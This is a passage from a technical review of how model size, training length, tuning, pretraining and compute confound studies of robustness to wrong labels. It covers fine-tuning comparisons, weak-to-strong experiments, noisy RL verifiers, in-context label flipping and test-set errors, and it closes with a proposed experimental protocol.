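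The clean runs are also too few to rule out occasional failures. With no failures in 20 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%. If noise had no effect, the 35-layer model's three failures would all occur in the 5% noise runs, and none in the clean runs, about 12% of the time by chance. The results at higher noise rates, where failures were more frequent, are stronger evidence that noise has an effect.

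The finding about width may also rest on models that were not equally well tuned. Zhang and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0001, which would shrink the weights by less than 4% over a whole run. If Kosson and colleagues are right that weight decay is mainly what keeps updates comparable, this may have been too weak to keep them comparable across widths.

Training both the 5-layer and 35-layer models at several learning rates would show how much of the difference is due to depth. If the deep model still failed more often at its own best rate, the learning-rate rule could not fully explain the difference.

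Changing the architecture can also prevent the failures. Zhang and colleagues added QK-layernorm to a 10-layer model with 540 million parameters. QK-layernorm rescales the vectors that a transformer compares when computing attention logits. With it, no run failed, even at 70% noise, where every run had failed before. If it works as well at 35 layers, shallow and deep models would no longer differ in failure rate, even with the learning rate unchanged.

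## Comparing pretrained models of different sizes

Developers release pretrained language models in several sizes. To compare their robustness to label noise, researchers often fine-tune them (train them further) on the same dataset, in which some labels are wrong. Each model has learned a great deal before fine-tuning, so the results depend on its earlier training as well as its parameter count.

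### What travels with size

Developers usually pretrain larger models on more text, and sometimes on a different mixture. They may also distill a larger model into a smaller one by training the small model to imitate the larger one's outputs. A distilled model can contain information that a model of its size would not have learned from ordinary text. Many models then go through instruction tuning, which is training on requests paired with good responses, and the recipe can differ between sizes.

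All of this changes how much a model already knows about the task. With two classes, D labels flipped at random at rate η are worth about D(1 − 2η)² clean ones. If pretraining taught a model as much about the task as m clean labels would have, then after fine-tuning it has the equivalent of

m + D(1 − 2η)²

clean labels. Take 10,000 fine-tuning examples with 40% noise, which are worth 400 clean ones. The noise takes a model with m = 1,000 from the equivalent of 11,000 clean labels to 1,400, and a model with m = 10,000 from 20,000 to 10,400. If error is inversely proportional to this number, noise multiplies the first model's error by 7.9 and the second's by 1.9. Parameter count appears nowhere in the calculation.

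Prior knowledge can be either a mediator or a confound. If two models are trained on the same text and the larger one learns more from it, the extra knowledge is part of the effect of size. If the larger model was trained on more text, or the smaller one was distilled from a better teacher, the resulting difference in knowledge is not an effect of size and confounds the comparison.

Models of nearly equal size can perform very differently because of their training history. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* used reinforcement learning with correct rewards to train three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters to write short programs. Their best scores were 0.905 for GLM4 9B, 0.900 for Qwen3 8B and 0.658 for Llama 3.1 8B. A researcher comparing models of different sizes from different families could easily mistake a gap like this for an effect of size.

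### Fine-tuning on noisy labels

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, from April 2026, compared three models of different sizes, each from a different family. All three had the same training and test examples, optimiser and shape of learning-rate schedule. The table shows what else differed between them on sentiment classification, where each model trained for three epochs on 10,000 reviews.

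| | GPT-2 | Qwen2 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 0.5 billion | 7 billion |
| Weights trained | All | Small added matrices | Small added matrices |
| Learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 |
| Batch size | 32 | 80 | 16 |
| Updates | About 940 | 375 | 1,875 |
| Accuracy, clean labels | 91.3% | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| Accuracy, 40% flipped | 75.5% | 57.7% | 85.1% |

The paper concludes that noise hurt the smaller models more on this task, but Qwen2, the middle-sized model, lost 37 points, more than twice as much as GPT-2. Qwen2 also received the fewest updates, so the order of the losses could reflect model family, training length or chance as easily as size.

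Chance could reverse the comparison between GPT-2 and Llama-2. When the experimenters trained Llama-2 at 40% noise with three more random seeds, it scored 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. Together with the original run, these average 72.9%, which is below GPT-2's single result. The 27.2% score may reflect a failure to produce valid labels rather than confusion between good and bad reviews, because an answer counted as correct only if the generated text matched the label.

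The choice of which labels to flip also mattered. GPT-2 scored 75.5% when the flipped examples were selected for their influence on the model, and 82.3% when they were chosen at random. The training method mattered less, at least for GPT-2, which scored 73.9% when the experimenters trained only small added matrices. They take this as proof that the method does not confound their results. The result is reassuring for a 124-million-parameter model on one task, but the comparison did not test the effects of the differences in learning rate and batch size.

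The translation results show the influence of prior knowledge more clearly. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2 and Llama-2 scored 18.3 and 16.6 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation, and GPT-2 scored 0.3. When 40% of the French sentences in the fine-tuning data were replaced with unrelated ones, Qwen2 scored 5% lower than it did after training on clean data, and Llama-2 scored 3% lower, although Llama-2 is 14 times larger. GPT-2 scored 64% lower. It had to learn French from the noisy examples, and it went through them 30 times, compared with 3 for Qwen2 and 10 for Llama-2.

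Khan and Misri (November 2026) tested only one model size. They trained their text classifier for four epochs with the same learning rates at every noise level, using one seed per noisy run. Under symmetric noise, the classifier lost 0.2 points at 10%, 3.4 at 20% and 8.7 at 40%. The 0.2-point loss is compatible with no effect. Replacing 20% of the labels with the most easily confused alternative caused a loss of 7.4 points.

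They also used the same corrupted labels to train a model with no pretraining, a logistic regression on word and character counts. It lost 6.9 points at 20% symmetric noise and 19.5 at 40%, about twice as much as the pretrained classifier. The pretrained classifier already answered 69.4% of the test questions correctly before fine-tuning, so it depended less on the new labels. The two models also differ enormously in size and design, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of pretraining.

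### Learning from a weaker model's mistakes

Weak-to-strong experiments come closer to isolating size. A small model labels the data, making some mistakes, and larger models train on those labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used models from the GPT-4 family, which shared a general architecture and pretraining dataset and had no instruction tuning. Their pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude, so compute still varied along with size.

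The team first fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. A larger student then trained on those labels, and a copy of the student trained on correct labels served as its ceiling. The main measure was the performance gap recovered,

PGR = (student − supervisor)/(ceiling − supervisor),

where each term is a score on correctly labelled test data. A GPT-4 student with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. An additional loss term that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Students recovered much less when they learned to predict which chatbot responses people prefer.

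PGR and final accuracy can rank students differently. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%. A student that reaches 70% with a ceiling of 80% has a PGR of 0.50. A larger student that reaches 75% with a ceiling of 95% has a PGR of 0.43, although it is more accurate. The accuracy drop is (1 − PGR) times the gap between ceiling and supervisor, or 10 points for the smaller student and 20 for the larger. Even at equal PGR, the model with the higher ceiling has the larger drop.

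Stopping rules also matter here. Burns and colleagues found that large students could overfit the weak labels within a single epoch, and they compared stopping by the true labels with stopping by the weak ones. A student can overfit this early without memorising individual examples, because the weak model's mistakes are systematic and can be learned from examples seen only once. Weak validation labels contain the same mistakes, so a checkpoint that imitates the weak model well will score well on them.

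*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) gives some theoretical support for early stopping. In its setting, with abundant data, an early-stopped student fits every correctly labeled training example and none with flipped labels. In the paper's experiments, longer training often reduced the student's accuracy to the supervisor's level or below. The guarantee covers only the early-stopped student, though the paper adds that early stopping is not strictly necessary in its finite-sample setting.

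Whether a larger student inherits more mistakes depends on which mistakes it can represent. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, argue that a student corrects its teacher when it cannot fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, derive an exact formula for a simple case. Their student learns the closest match to the supervisor's labels within a fixed set of linear functions, with unlimited data and squared loss. Its error is then

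(the part of the truth it cannot represent) + (the part of the supervisor's error it can represent).

If a larger student can represent everything a smaller one can, and more, it misses less of the truth but reproduces more of the supervisor's error. Suppose the supervisor's squared error is 5, of which the small student can represent 1 and the large student all 5. If the small student cannot represent a part of the truth worth 2 that the large one can, its error is 1 + 2 = 3, lower than the large student's 5. If that part is worth 6, the small student's error is 7 and the large student does better. Labels with the same error can therefore favour either size.

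Pretraining affects what a student can represent easily, so two students of equal size may inherit different mistakes. Burns and colleagues raise a related concern, which they call pretraining leakage. Their students had pretrained on text written by people, who perform these tasks well, so training on the weak labels may only have brought out knowledge the students already had.

### A ranking that reversed in reinforcement learning

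*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, by Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), shows that a comparison between two sizes can be fragile. The team trained Qwen3 models on 374 short programming problems. For each problem, the model wrote 16 programs, and unit tests scored them. Training made programs that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. To add noise, the team inverted all of a problem's test results together with probability p, making a new random draw each time the problem came up.

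Inverting a whole group's scores reverses the direction of the update. If each group is inverted with probability p, the average signal is 1 − 2p times the clean one, leaving aside programs with formatting errors, so a fifth of the clean signal remains at 40% noise. The team measured performance on 90 other problems, using the correct tests.

The 4-billion-parameter model originally led at 40% noise, with a best score of 0.804. The table shows how the 8-billion-parameter model's score changed when the team added runs for it, some of them longer.

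| Qwen3 8B at 40% noise | Score |
|---|---|
| Original comparison, best checkpoint | 0.769 |
| Four seeds, best checkpoint at any step | 0.817 |
| Four seeds, best checkpoint up to step 259 | 0.817 |
| Four seeds, average of steps 239 and 259 | 0.806 |

The extra seeds account for the reversal, because later checkpoints made no visible difference to the average at this noise rate. If the original 0.769 came from one of the four seeds, the other three averaged about 0.833, so the first run was unlucky. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.035, as large as the original gap between the two sizes. With four seeds, the 95% confidence interval for the larger model's average is about 0.76 to 0.87, and the smaller model's score is well inside it.

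Unequal numbers of checkpoints also bias comparisons of best scores. The original runs recorded a score every 20 steps, while most later noisy runs did so every 10 steps, and some continued for much longer. Suppose a model has stopped improving and each of its scores has an independent random error of one point. The best of 14 scores will exceed its true level by 1.7 points on average, and the best of 50 by about 2.2 points. Errors at real checkpoints are not independent, so the actual difference is probably smaller.

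Checkpoint selection matters more when training is unstable. At 50% noise, the larger model's best scores averaged 0.599, but its average over two fixed steps late in training was 0.355. At 40%, the difference was about one point. The smaller model has no published score at those fixed steps, so its best score of 0.804 is not comparable with the larger model's late average of 0.806.

Even a firm difference between the two sizes could have had causes other than size. Both models trained with a single learning rate, 0.000001, and their earlier training could have given them different starting points. One likely difference is how well they already formatted their answers. A program without a properly marked code block received a penalty that the noise never changed. At 50% noise, the test results carried no useful information on average, yet the 8-billion-parameter model's best score still rose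 from 0.487 before training to 0.599. Some of that gain may have come from learning the required format, and a model that had already learned it in instruction tuning would gain less.

Redrawn noise also does not show the risk of using a judge that consistently makes the same mistakes. When Qwen3 4B replaced the tests in judging the 8-billion-parameter model's programs, the model's score peaked at 0.704 after only 39 steps and ended at 0.652. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.871. Each result comes from one run, and the judges differed in both how often they erred and what kinds of errors they made.

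### Wrong labels in the prompt

A language model can also learn a task from a few labelled examples in its prompt. Unlike in noisy training, its weights do not change, so it cannot memorise wrong labels in them, and there are no epochs, learning rate or stopping rule. Wrong labels in the prompt instead test how closely the model's predictions follow the examples rather than what it learned in pretraining.

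*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) measures this with a straight-line fit,

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ · (share of examples with correct labels),

and calls the slope β₁ sensitivity. Across 17 classification datasets, the average slope was as high as 0.31 in one setting, meaning that accuracy fell by about 31 points between all-correct and all-wrong labels. Individual datasets ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815.

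The paper compares five models, from GPT-2 XL with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. Larger models generally lost more accuracy to wrong labels up to 6 billion parameters. Beyond that size, this sensitivity levelled off while accuracy with correct labels kept rising. The models come from different families, so their pretraining data varied along with their size.

A model can have a low slope without being robust. One that guesses at random has a slope of zero because it does equally badly with right and wrong labels. In the paper's experiments, sensitivity was low on tasks where a model barely beat guessing. Some of the rise in sensitivity with model size may therefore reflect small models' inability to learn from the examples at all. The prompting method also affected sensitivity, and calibrating the model's output probabilities lowered it while generally improving accuracy.

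Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, propose a reason why larger models might attend more to noise. They analyse a simplified transformer that solves a regression problem from M examples in its prompt. Its size is r, the number of directions in the input that its attention can use. After enough pretraining, the best model of size r uses the r directions in which inputs vary most. Let S be the strength of the pattern within those directions, U the strength of the part outside them and σ² the variance of the label noise. The expected error is then about

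U + [(r + 1)S + rU + rσ²]/M.

A larger model misses less of the pattern, which lowers U, but lets in more noise. If the smaller model already covers the whole pattern, going from r to r′ directions adds (r′ − r)(S + σ²)/M to the error. With M = 16 examples and S = σ² = 1, going from four directions to eight adds 0.5. Half of this increase comes from random variation among the inputs in the prompt, so it would remain even with perfect labels. With 160 examples, the total increase is 0.05.

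They reach a similar result for a nonlinear task, measuring model size by the number of attention heads. In that task, a model with half as many heads lets through half as much irrelevant variation, measured by average squared magnitude. Both results concern ideally pretrained toy models, and neither rank nor head count is the same as parameter count.

Shi and colleagues also flipped labels in prompts of 16 examples for Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Larger models were more accurate with correct labels but lost more accuracy as the share of flipped labels grew, while the accuracy of smaller models stayed nearly constant. The pattern was similar or stronger in models without instruction tuning, so comparing a tuned model with an untuned one could mistake an effect of tuning for an effect of size. The 3-billion-parameter model probably also has a different training history, since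 Meta released no model of that size in the two Llama generations the paper cites.

When every label in the prompt is flipped, the examples consistently define the opposite task, so they are not noisy in the ordinary sense. A model that learns this task from the prompt will correctly answer "negative" for a cheerful review, and its accuracy against the usual labels will be low as a result. Whether this is a weakness depends on whether the user meant the labels to be taken at face value.

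### Errors in the test labels

Test sets also contain labeling mistakes. As in noisy validation labels, random mistakes shrink the differences between models without changing their order, although two close models could still swap places by chance if the test set is small.

Systematic errors can change the order, because a model may reproduce them. If the test labels come from the same process as the training labels, a model that has learned the process's mistakes earns credit for repeating them. Let b be the share of mislabelled test images for which the model gives the wrong test label, and c the share for which it gives the true class. Then

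measured accuracy − true accuracy = η(b − c).

b − c depends only on the model's accuracy under symmetric noise, but under systematic noise it can differ greatly between two models with similar accuracy. The table gives an invented example with 6% of test labels wrong.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on correctly labelled images | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Repeats the wrong label on mislabelled images (b) | 10% | 60% |
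| Gives the true class on mislabelled images (c) | 70% | 30% |
| Measured accuracy | 75.3% | 78.8% |
| True accuracy | 78.9% | 77.0% |

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for such effects in ten widely used datasets. An algorithm flagged labels that disagreed with a trained model's predictions, and five crowdworkers checked each flagged example that was sent for review. The researchers estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3% and found that the mislabelling was mainly systematic.

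Correcting the labels left the overall ranking of 34 pretrained ImageNet models largely unchanged. The ranking reversed only on the mislabelled images for which crowdworkers agreed on a correction, about 2.9% of the images left after the team removed ambiguous ones. On these images, the small ResNet-18 rose from last place under the original labels to first under the corrected ones, while the much larger NASNet fell from first to 29th. The team calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 on the corrected test set if such images made up 9% of it, assuming that additional errors would resemble the ones already found.

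The way the team selected the images may exaggerate the reversal. For ImageNet, the flagging algorithm used a ResNet-50's predictions, and an image entered the subset only if the crowdworkers agreed with the label the algorithm suggested. Models that resemble ResNet-50 therefore had an advantage on that subset, and ResNet-50 itself moved up to second place. This advantage does not easily explain why ResNet-18 finished ahead of ResNet-50.

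Northcutt and colleagues leave the cause open. Larger models may learn systematic training errors more closely, or they may be more sensitive to the change in labels. They may also have benefited from years of design choices that researchers made by comparing scores on the uncorrected benchmark. In that last case, the reversal would come from how the models were developed, and a small network developed the same way could show it too.

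## Experimental designs that separate size from its confounds

Before measuring how size affects robustness to wrong labels, an experimenter has to decide which consequences of size belong to the effect.

### Confounds and mediators of size

Tuning quality and the amount of training data are confounds because the experimenter can change either one while keeping the network the same, for example by choosing a different learning rate or a larger dataset. An accuracy gap caused by either choice is not an effect of size.

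Speed of fitting is a mediator because model size affects it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that larger language models reached the same loss in fewer steps and on fewer tokens. Liu and Lu found the same with arithmetic data in which some answers were wrong, under three optimisers. Greater size can therefore lower clean-test accuracy by making a network memorise wrong labels earlier.

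An epoch-matched comparison includes the effect that size has through memorisation, while a loss-matched comparison removes it. Suppose a large network scores 4 points below a small one after 100 epochs, but the gap disappears when both stop at the same training loss. Both results can be correct. The large network does worse after 100 epochs because it has memorised more by then.

Matching networks on training loss only roughly controls for how many wrong labels they have memorised. With 40% wrong labels, one network might reproduce every correct label and a quarter of the wrong ones, while another reproduces 90% of the correct labels and 40% of the wrong ones. Both have a training accuracy of 70%, and the same can happen with loss. When the noise is artificial, the experimenter knows which labels are wrong and can instead match networks on the fraction of wrong labels they have memorised.

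In single-pass training, matching models by training loss leaves little to compare, because two models that stop at the same training loss have nearly the same test loss on noisy labels by construction. The models can still differ in how much data they needed to reach that loss.

### Is there one true effect?

People who ask whether larger networks are really more robust assume that the question has a single answer despite the conflicting studies. This assumption depends on at least three premises.

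An experimenter can't change a network's size and keep everything else the same, because a network with ten times the parameters needs either more compute, a smaller dataset or fewer epochs.

Comparisons that treat size as one quantity can miss differences between the effects of depth and width. These differences are small for loss on ordinary text. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model with 6 layers of width 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers of width 1,600. But when Zhang and colleagues put random tokens in the training text, increasing depth raised the rate of failed runs far more than increasing width did. Du and colleagues report that a 4-layer model of width 256 memorised every wrong answer in its training set and an 8-layer model of width 128 did not, and conclude that wider models memorise better. Their comparison is weaker evidence about shape because the wider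 model also has about twice as many parameters. A standard transformer has about 12 × layers × width² parameters outside its vocabulary layers, which gives 3.1 million for the wider model and 1.6 million for the deeper one.

The remaining premise is that the effect of size does not depend on the values of the other factors. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, tested something close to this with language models trained on repeated text, without added noise. They compared R epochs over U unique tokens with a single pass over the same total number of fresh tokens. Repetition raised the loss by about

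ΔL = 0.0203 · z^1.07 bits per byte, where z = (R − 1) · N/U

and N counts all parameters. Take four epochs over a billion unique tokens. A model with 100 million parameters has z = 0.3 and pays 0.006 bits per byte, while one with a billion parameters has z = 3 and pays 0.066. If the larger model gets ten billion unique tokens, its z and its cost fall back to those of the smaller one.

Repetition has a larger effect on larger models here, so the trend with size depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. Chai and Xiong used three experimental designs.

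| Held fixed across sizes | Range of sizes | Result as models grew |
|---|---|---|
| Unique tokens | 127 million to 2 billion | Best number of epochs fell from 15.3 to 3.6 |
| Unique tokens per parameter | 23 million to 1.2 billion | Best number of epochs stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 on web text, and drifted from 3.1 to 2.5 on code |
| Training tokens per parameter, with half from a subset repeated eight times | 45 million to 1.2 billion | Cost of repetition fell by 33% on web text and 21% on code |

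Larger models looked much less tolerant of repetition in one design, about equally tolerant in another and more tolerant in the last. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found a similar dependence on N/U in a grid of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters. Strong weight decay cut the penalty by about 70%, so regularisation also affects the result. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, report that formulas with separate terms for size and data fit such experiments substantially worse than one that couples them. None of the three teams added wrong labels, but fixed wrong labels do much of their harm through repetition, so there is little reason to expect size and noise to act independently.

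One could define a single true effect of size as the difference in the best accuracy each size can reach on a given noisy dataset with unlimited tuning and compute. That effect is well defined, but it is specific to one dataset, one kind of noise and one way of growing the network, and it doesn't show how the sizes compare when tuning and compute are limited.

### What each rule holds fixed

The table lists the common rules for matching networks of different sizes.

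| Rule | Holds fixed | Lets vary | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same epochs | Dataset and passes over it | Compute, stage of memorisation | Which size does better after this many passes? |
| Same steps | Number of updates | Compute, stage of memorisation, and examples seen if batch sizes differ | Which size does better after this many updates? |
| Same compute | Training operations | Epochs or amount of data, stage of memorisation | Which size should I train on this budget? |
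| Same training loss | Overall fit to the given labels | Epochs, compute, mix of correct and wrong labels fitted | Does size matter apart from how far training has got? |
| Same EMC | Number of examples the procedure can fit | Whatever the experimenter changed to equalise it | Does size matter apart from capacity? |
| Each size at its tuned best | Tuning effort and selection rule | Learning rate, regularisation, epochs, compute | What is the best result each size can give? |

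Matching on effective model complexity (EMC) is the hardest rule to apply, because the experimenter has to find the largest noisy sample each procedure can fit, then shorten the larger network's training or regularise it more heavily until the two EMCs match. Under Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues' measure, which excludes training time, networks from one family usually have equal EMC only if they are about the same size, so the rule is more useful for comparing different architectures.

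Some studies use rules that are not in the table. For example, *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* mostly lengthens training as noise rises, to keep exposure to correct labels constant.

### Counting compute

For a transformer in which every parameter processes every token (a dense one), the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 · N · D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, counting repeats. Kaplan and colleagues derived it with the same count of operations per parameter as in a plain fully connected network.

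Their formula leaves out the computation used to compare tokens with each other, which would add about (context length)/(12 × width) to the formula's result. With a context of 2,048 tokens, that is 33% at width 512 and 3% at width 5,120. The formula also leaves out the vocabulary layers, which make up most of a very small model. In a table in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Kaplan's way of counting gives 0.33 million parameters for a model that otherwise has 5.2 million, and 826 million for one that otherwise has 902 million. The larger model is therefore about 2,500 times the size of the smaller one by Kaplan's count, but 174 times by the other.

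*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) included the vocabulary layers in its detailed count of operations. For six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, that count was between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND.

The formula needs changing for other architectures and training methods:

- In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (2021) gives a training cost that does not depend on the number of experts, and *FLAME-MoE* (2025) replaces N with the number of active parameters. Active parameters may also be the better measure for noise, since Zhang and colleagues found that dense and mixture-of-experts models with equal active parameters had comparable failure rates.
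- Recomputing intermediate results to save memory adds another forward pass, which raises the factor from 6 to 8.
- Training small added matrices on top of frozen weights lowers it to about 4, because training computes no corrections for the frozen weights.
- A convolutional network reuses each weight across the image. A filter that covers a 32 × 32 image applies each of its weights about 1,024 times, so parameter count can't stand in for compute when architectures differ.

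### One pair of networks under every rule

Suppose a dataset has 40% wrong labels, and one network has ten times as many parameters as another. The same amount of compute trains the small network for 100 epochs or the large one for 10. To isolate the effect of the rules, assume the networks differ only in speed, with the large one going through every stage in half as many epochs. The numbers below are invented.

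| Epochs, small network | Epochs, large network | Wrong labels memorised | Accuracy, noisy labels | Accuracy, clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 70% | 84% |
| 10 | 5 | 2% | 88% | 91% |
| 20 | 10 | 5% | 90% | 93% |
| 100 | 50 | 90% | 66% | 95% |
| 200 or more | 100 or more | 98% | 62% | 95% |

The next table applies each rule to this pair. Except in the last row, the clean run lasts as long as the noisy one.

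| Rule | Epochs, small | Epochs, large | Accuracy drop, small | Accuracy drop, large | Apparent advantage of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same epochs | 100 | 100 | 29 | 33 | −4 points |
| Same steps, large network using half the batch size | 100 | 50 | 29 | 29 | 0 |
| Same compute | 100 | 10 | 29 | 3 | +26 points |
| Same training loss | 100 | 50 | 29 | 29 | 0 |
| Same EMC | 100 | 50 | 29 | 29 | 0 |
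| Best epoch of each run | 20 noisy, 100 clean | 10 noisy, 50 clean | 5 | 5 | 0 |

At equal compute, the large network looks far more robust only because its training stopped before it memorised. The zero in the same-steps row depends on the particular batch sizes used, and on the assumption that smaller batches do not change how much a network learns per epoch. With equal batch sizes, the same-steps result would match the equal-epochs result.

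The compute-matched result also depends on the budget. With a tenth of the compute, the small network trains for 10 epochs and the large one for one. Their accuracy falls by 3 and 14 points respectively, so greater size now appears to increase the loss by 11 points. With ten times the original compute, both networks finish memorising and the difference is zero. A compute-matched study therefore needs to test several budgets.

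Suppose the large network has k times the parameters and fits s times faster per epoch. The compute for E epochs of the small network is then enough for E/k epochs of the large one, which achieve as much fitting as sE/k epochs of the small one. The large network is therefore at an earlier stage whenever s is less than k, which is common but not guaranteed. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* fitted a formula to small transformers in which doubling the size of a model that barely had room for its data made memorisation about nine times faster. In that case, a compute-matched comparison would measure the larger model at a later stage of memorisation.

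### What existing designs can show about noise

#### Families trained with equal compute

Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations. Within a budget, a model's size determined how many tokens it was trained on. At every budget, loss fell and then rose as size increased, so they could identify the best size for that budget. They concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended growing the model 5.5-fold and the data only 1.8-fold.

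Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of this disagreement to learning-rate schedules. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all runs, and a model whose learning rate has not finished decaying has a higher loss than one trained for the same time on a schedule of the right length. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that the two teams also counted parameters and compute differently. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* traces the gap to the cost of the final layer, the length of the warm-up and optimiser settings that did not suit every model size, and finds that the decay schedule was not essential. Unequal tuning can change a conclusion about size even without label noise.

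These families have no noisy runs, and the data hardly repeat, so they can't show how size affects the memorisation of repeated errors. Adding noise to them would also confound size with the amount of data, because at equal compute a model ten times larger trains on a tenth as many tokens. Under the formula fitted by Subramanyam and colleagues, the same noise rate would then raise the larger model's loss about 2.5 times as much because it had less text. Matching on compute can therefore make large models look fragile when they train in a single pass and robust when they train on a small dataset that repeats.

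#### The Pythia suite

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained language models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same text in the same order. Each model took 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens, and the team released 154 checkpoints per model. The models therefore match in data, steps and epochs, but not in compute. The largest used about 170 times as much compute as the smallest if the parameter count used to estimate it includes the vocabulary layers, and about 600 times as much if it doesn't.

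The peak learning rate in the Pythia models falls from 0.001 in the smallest to 0.00012 in the largest, although *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) describes the models as varying only in parameter count. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) notes that equal steps in Pythia mean equal tokens but not equal loss, compute or training progress. It also leaves out the 1-billion-parameter model, partly because that model alone used a different number format in training. One learning rate for all sizes would probably suit some of them badly, but Biderman and colleagues largely followed the settings of GPT-3, so it is unclear how well each rate suits its model.

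Pythia has no runs with added noise, so it can't show how much noise lowers accuracy. Because the order of its training data is known, researchers can check which errors in the text each model size had been trained on by a given checkpoint, and how many it reproduces. To study gender bias, Biderman and colleagues also retrained the last 7% and 21% of some runs with altered pronouns. The same method could add random errors to the last 7% of training at every size, using 7% of the original compute. This would measure the effect of late noise on models that had already done most of their learning.

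#### Work on repeated data

Repetition experiments come closer to the conditions under which wrong labels do harm. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises earlier work as finding almost no harm from repetition up to about four epochs, useful gains up to about 16 and none past 40. Chai and Xiong's formula implies that these limits depend on the model. When the total training text is about 20 tokens per parameter, z is about 0.6 and four epochs add only 0.01 bits per byte to the loss. They would add more in a larger model trained on the same text.

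The two baselines in this work are also useful for studying label noise. Comparing R epochs with one epoch on the same data shows whether training longer is worthwhile. Comparing R epochs with a single pass over equally many fresh examples shows how much repetition hurts. Running both comparisons with noisy labels, at the same noise rate throughout, would separate the harm of seeing wrong labels at all from the harm of seeing the same wrong labels repeatedly.

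Chai and Xiong also found that training can differ even when the counts are equal. When they repeated each portion of the data several times in a row instead of once per epoch, loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte. An epoch-matched comparison should therefore use the same order of examples for every size. Their models had no weight decay, so the numbers may differ under standard regularisation.

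#### A memorisation study at 10²¹ operations

In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared diffusion language models of different sizes. These models fill in hidden tokens over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. They report pretraining models of 170 million, 629 million and 1.1 billion parameters with 10²¹ operations each. They then trained each model for one epoch on emails from the energy company Enron and tested whether it could complete email addresses from 3,000 of those emails.

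With up to 10,000 attempts per address, the three models had at least a 50% chance of producing 2, 10 and 16 addresses respectively. The difference between 10 and 16 could easily be chance. For an ordinary left-to-right model with 1.1 billion parameters, the count was 213, so the type of model mattered far more than size over this range.

All the models in the study used the same amount of compute for pretraining, but each trained on the emails for one epoch, so the largest used about 6.5 times as much compute on the emails as the smallest. Faster fitting could explain why the largest model memorised more.

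The pretraining budget is also uncertain. Under the 6ND estimate, 10²¹ operations would give the largest model 152 billion tokens, but the paper elsewhere reports 15.6 billion for the left-to-right model of the same size and training set-up, which implies about 10²⁰ operations. With 10²¹ operations, the smallest model would have processed 980 billion tokens and had to repeat some text, because its corpus contains only about 627 billion. No model would have needed to repeat text with 10²⁰.

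The email addresses were correct, so the results concern memorisation, not robustness to errors. If the team replaced some of the addresses with wrong ones, they could measure how often models of each size reproduced the errors and how much their other predictions got worse.

#### Noise at several sizes

Of these designs, only Zhang and colleagues' crosses size with noise and includes clean runs at every size. They measured how often runs failed, and the models that finish training could rank differently on accuracy. For the size comparison, they used a learning-rate schedule designed for 15 trillion tokens but stopped after about 5 billion. The learning rate had barely begun to fall, so the results apply only to the start of a long run.

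### A full protocol

An experiment that separates these factors would vary size, epochs, amount of data and noise together. Yang (2025), in *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law*, illustrates the alternative in one of its case studies, which varies model size, data and training time one at a time while holding the other two fixed. That is cheaper, but it cannot reveal whether the effect of size changes with the amount of data. A grid can. The protocol would have these parts:

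1. At least four sizes from one family, all grown in the same way. Width and depth need separate experiments.
2. Two or more dataset sizes, with the smaller set contained in the larger.
3. Noise rates of 0%, 20% and 40%, for example. The experimenter draws the wrong labels once per replicate and gives the same ones to every size. The labels that are wrong at 20% stay wrong at 40%. Each replicate has a new draw, so that the result doesn't depend on one set of mistakes.
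4. A clean-trained twin for every noisy run, with the same starting parameters, order of examples and maximum number of epochs.
5. Equal tuning effort in every cell of the grid, including the clean ones, followed by new runs with new seeds at the chosen settings. The new runs matter because the best score in a search is partly luck.
6. A stopping rule that the experimenter writes down beforehand, including whether the validation labels are noisy or clean.
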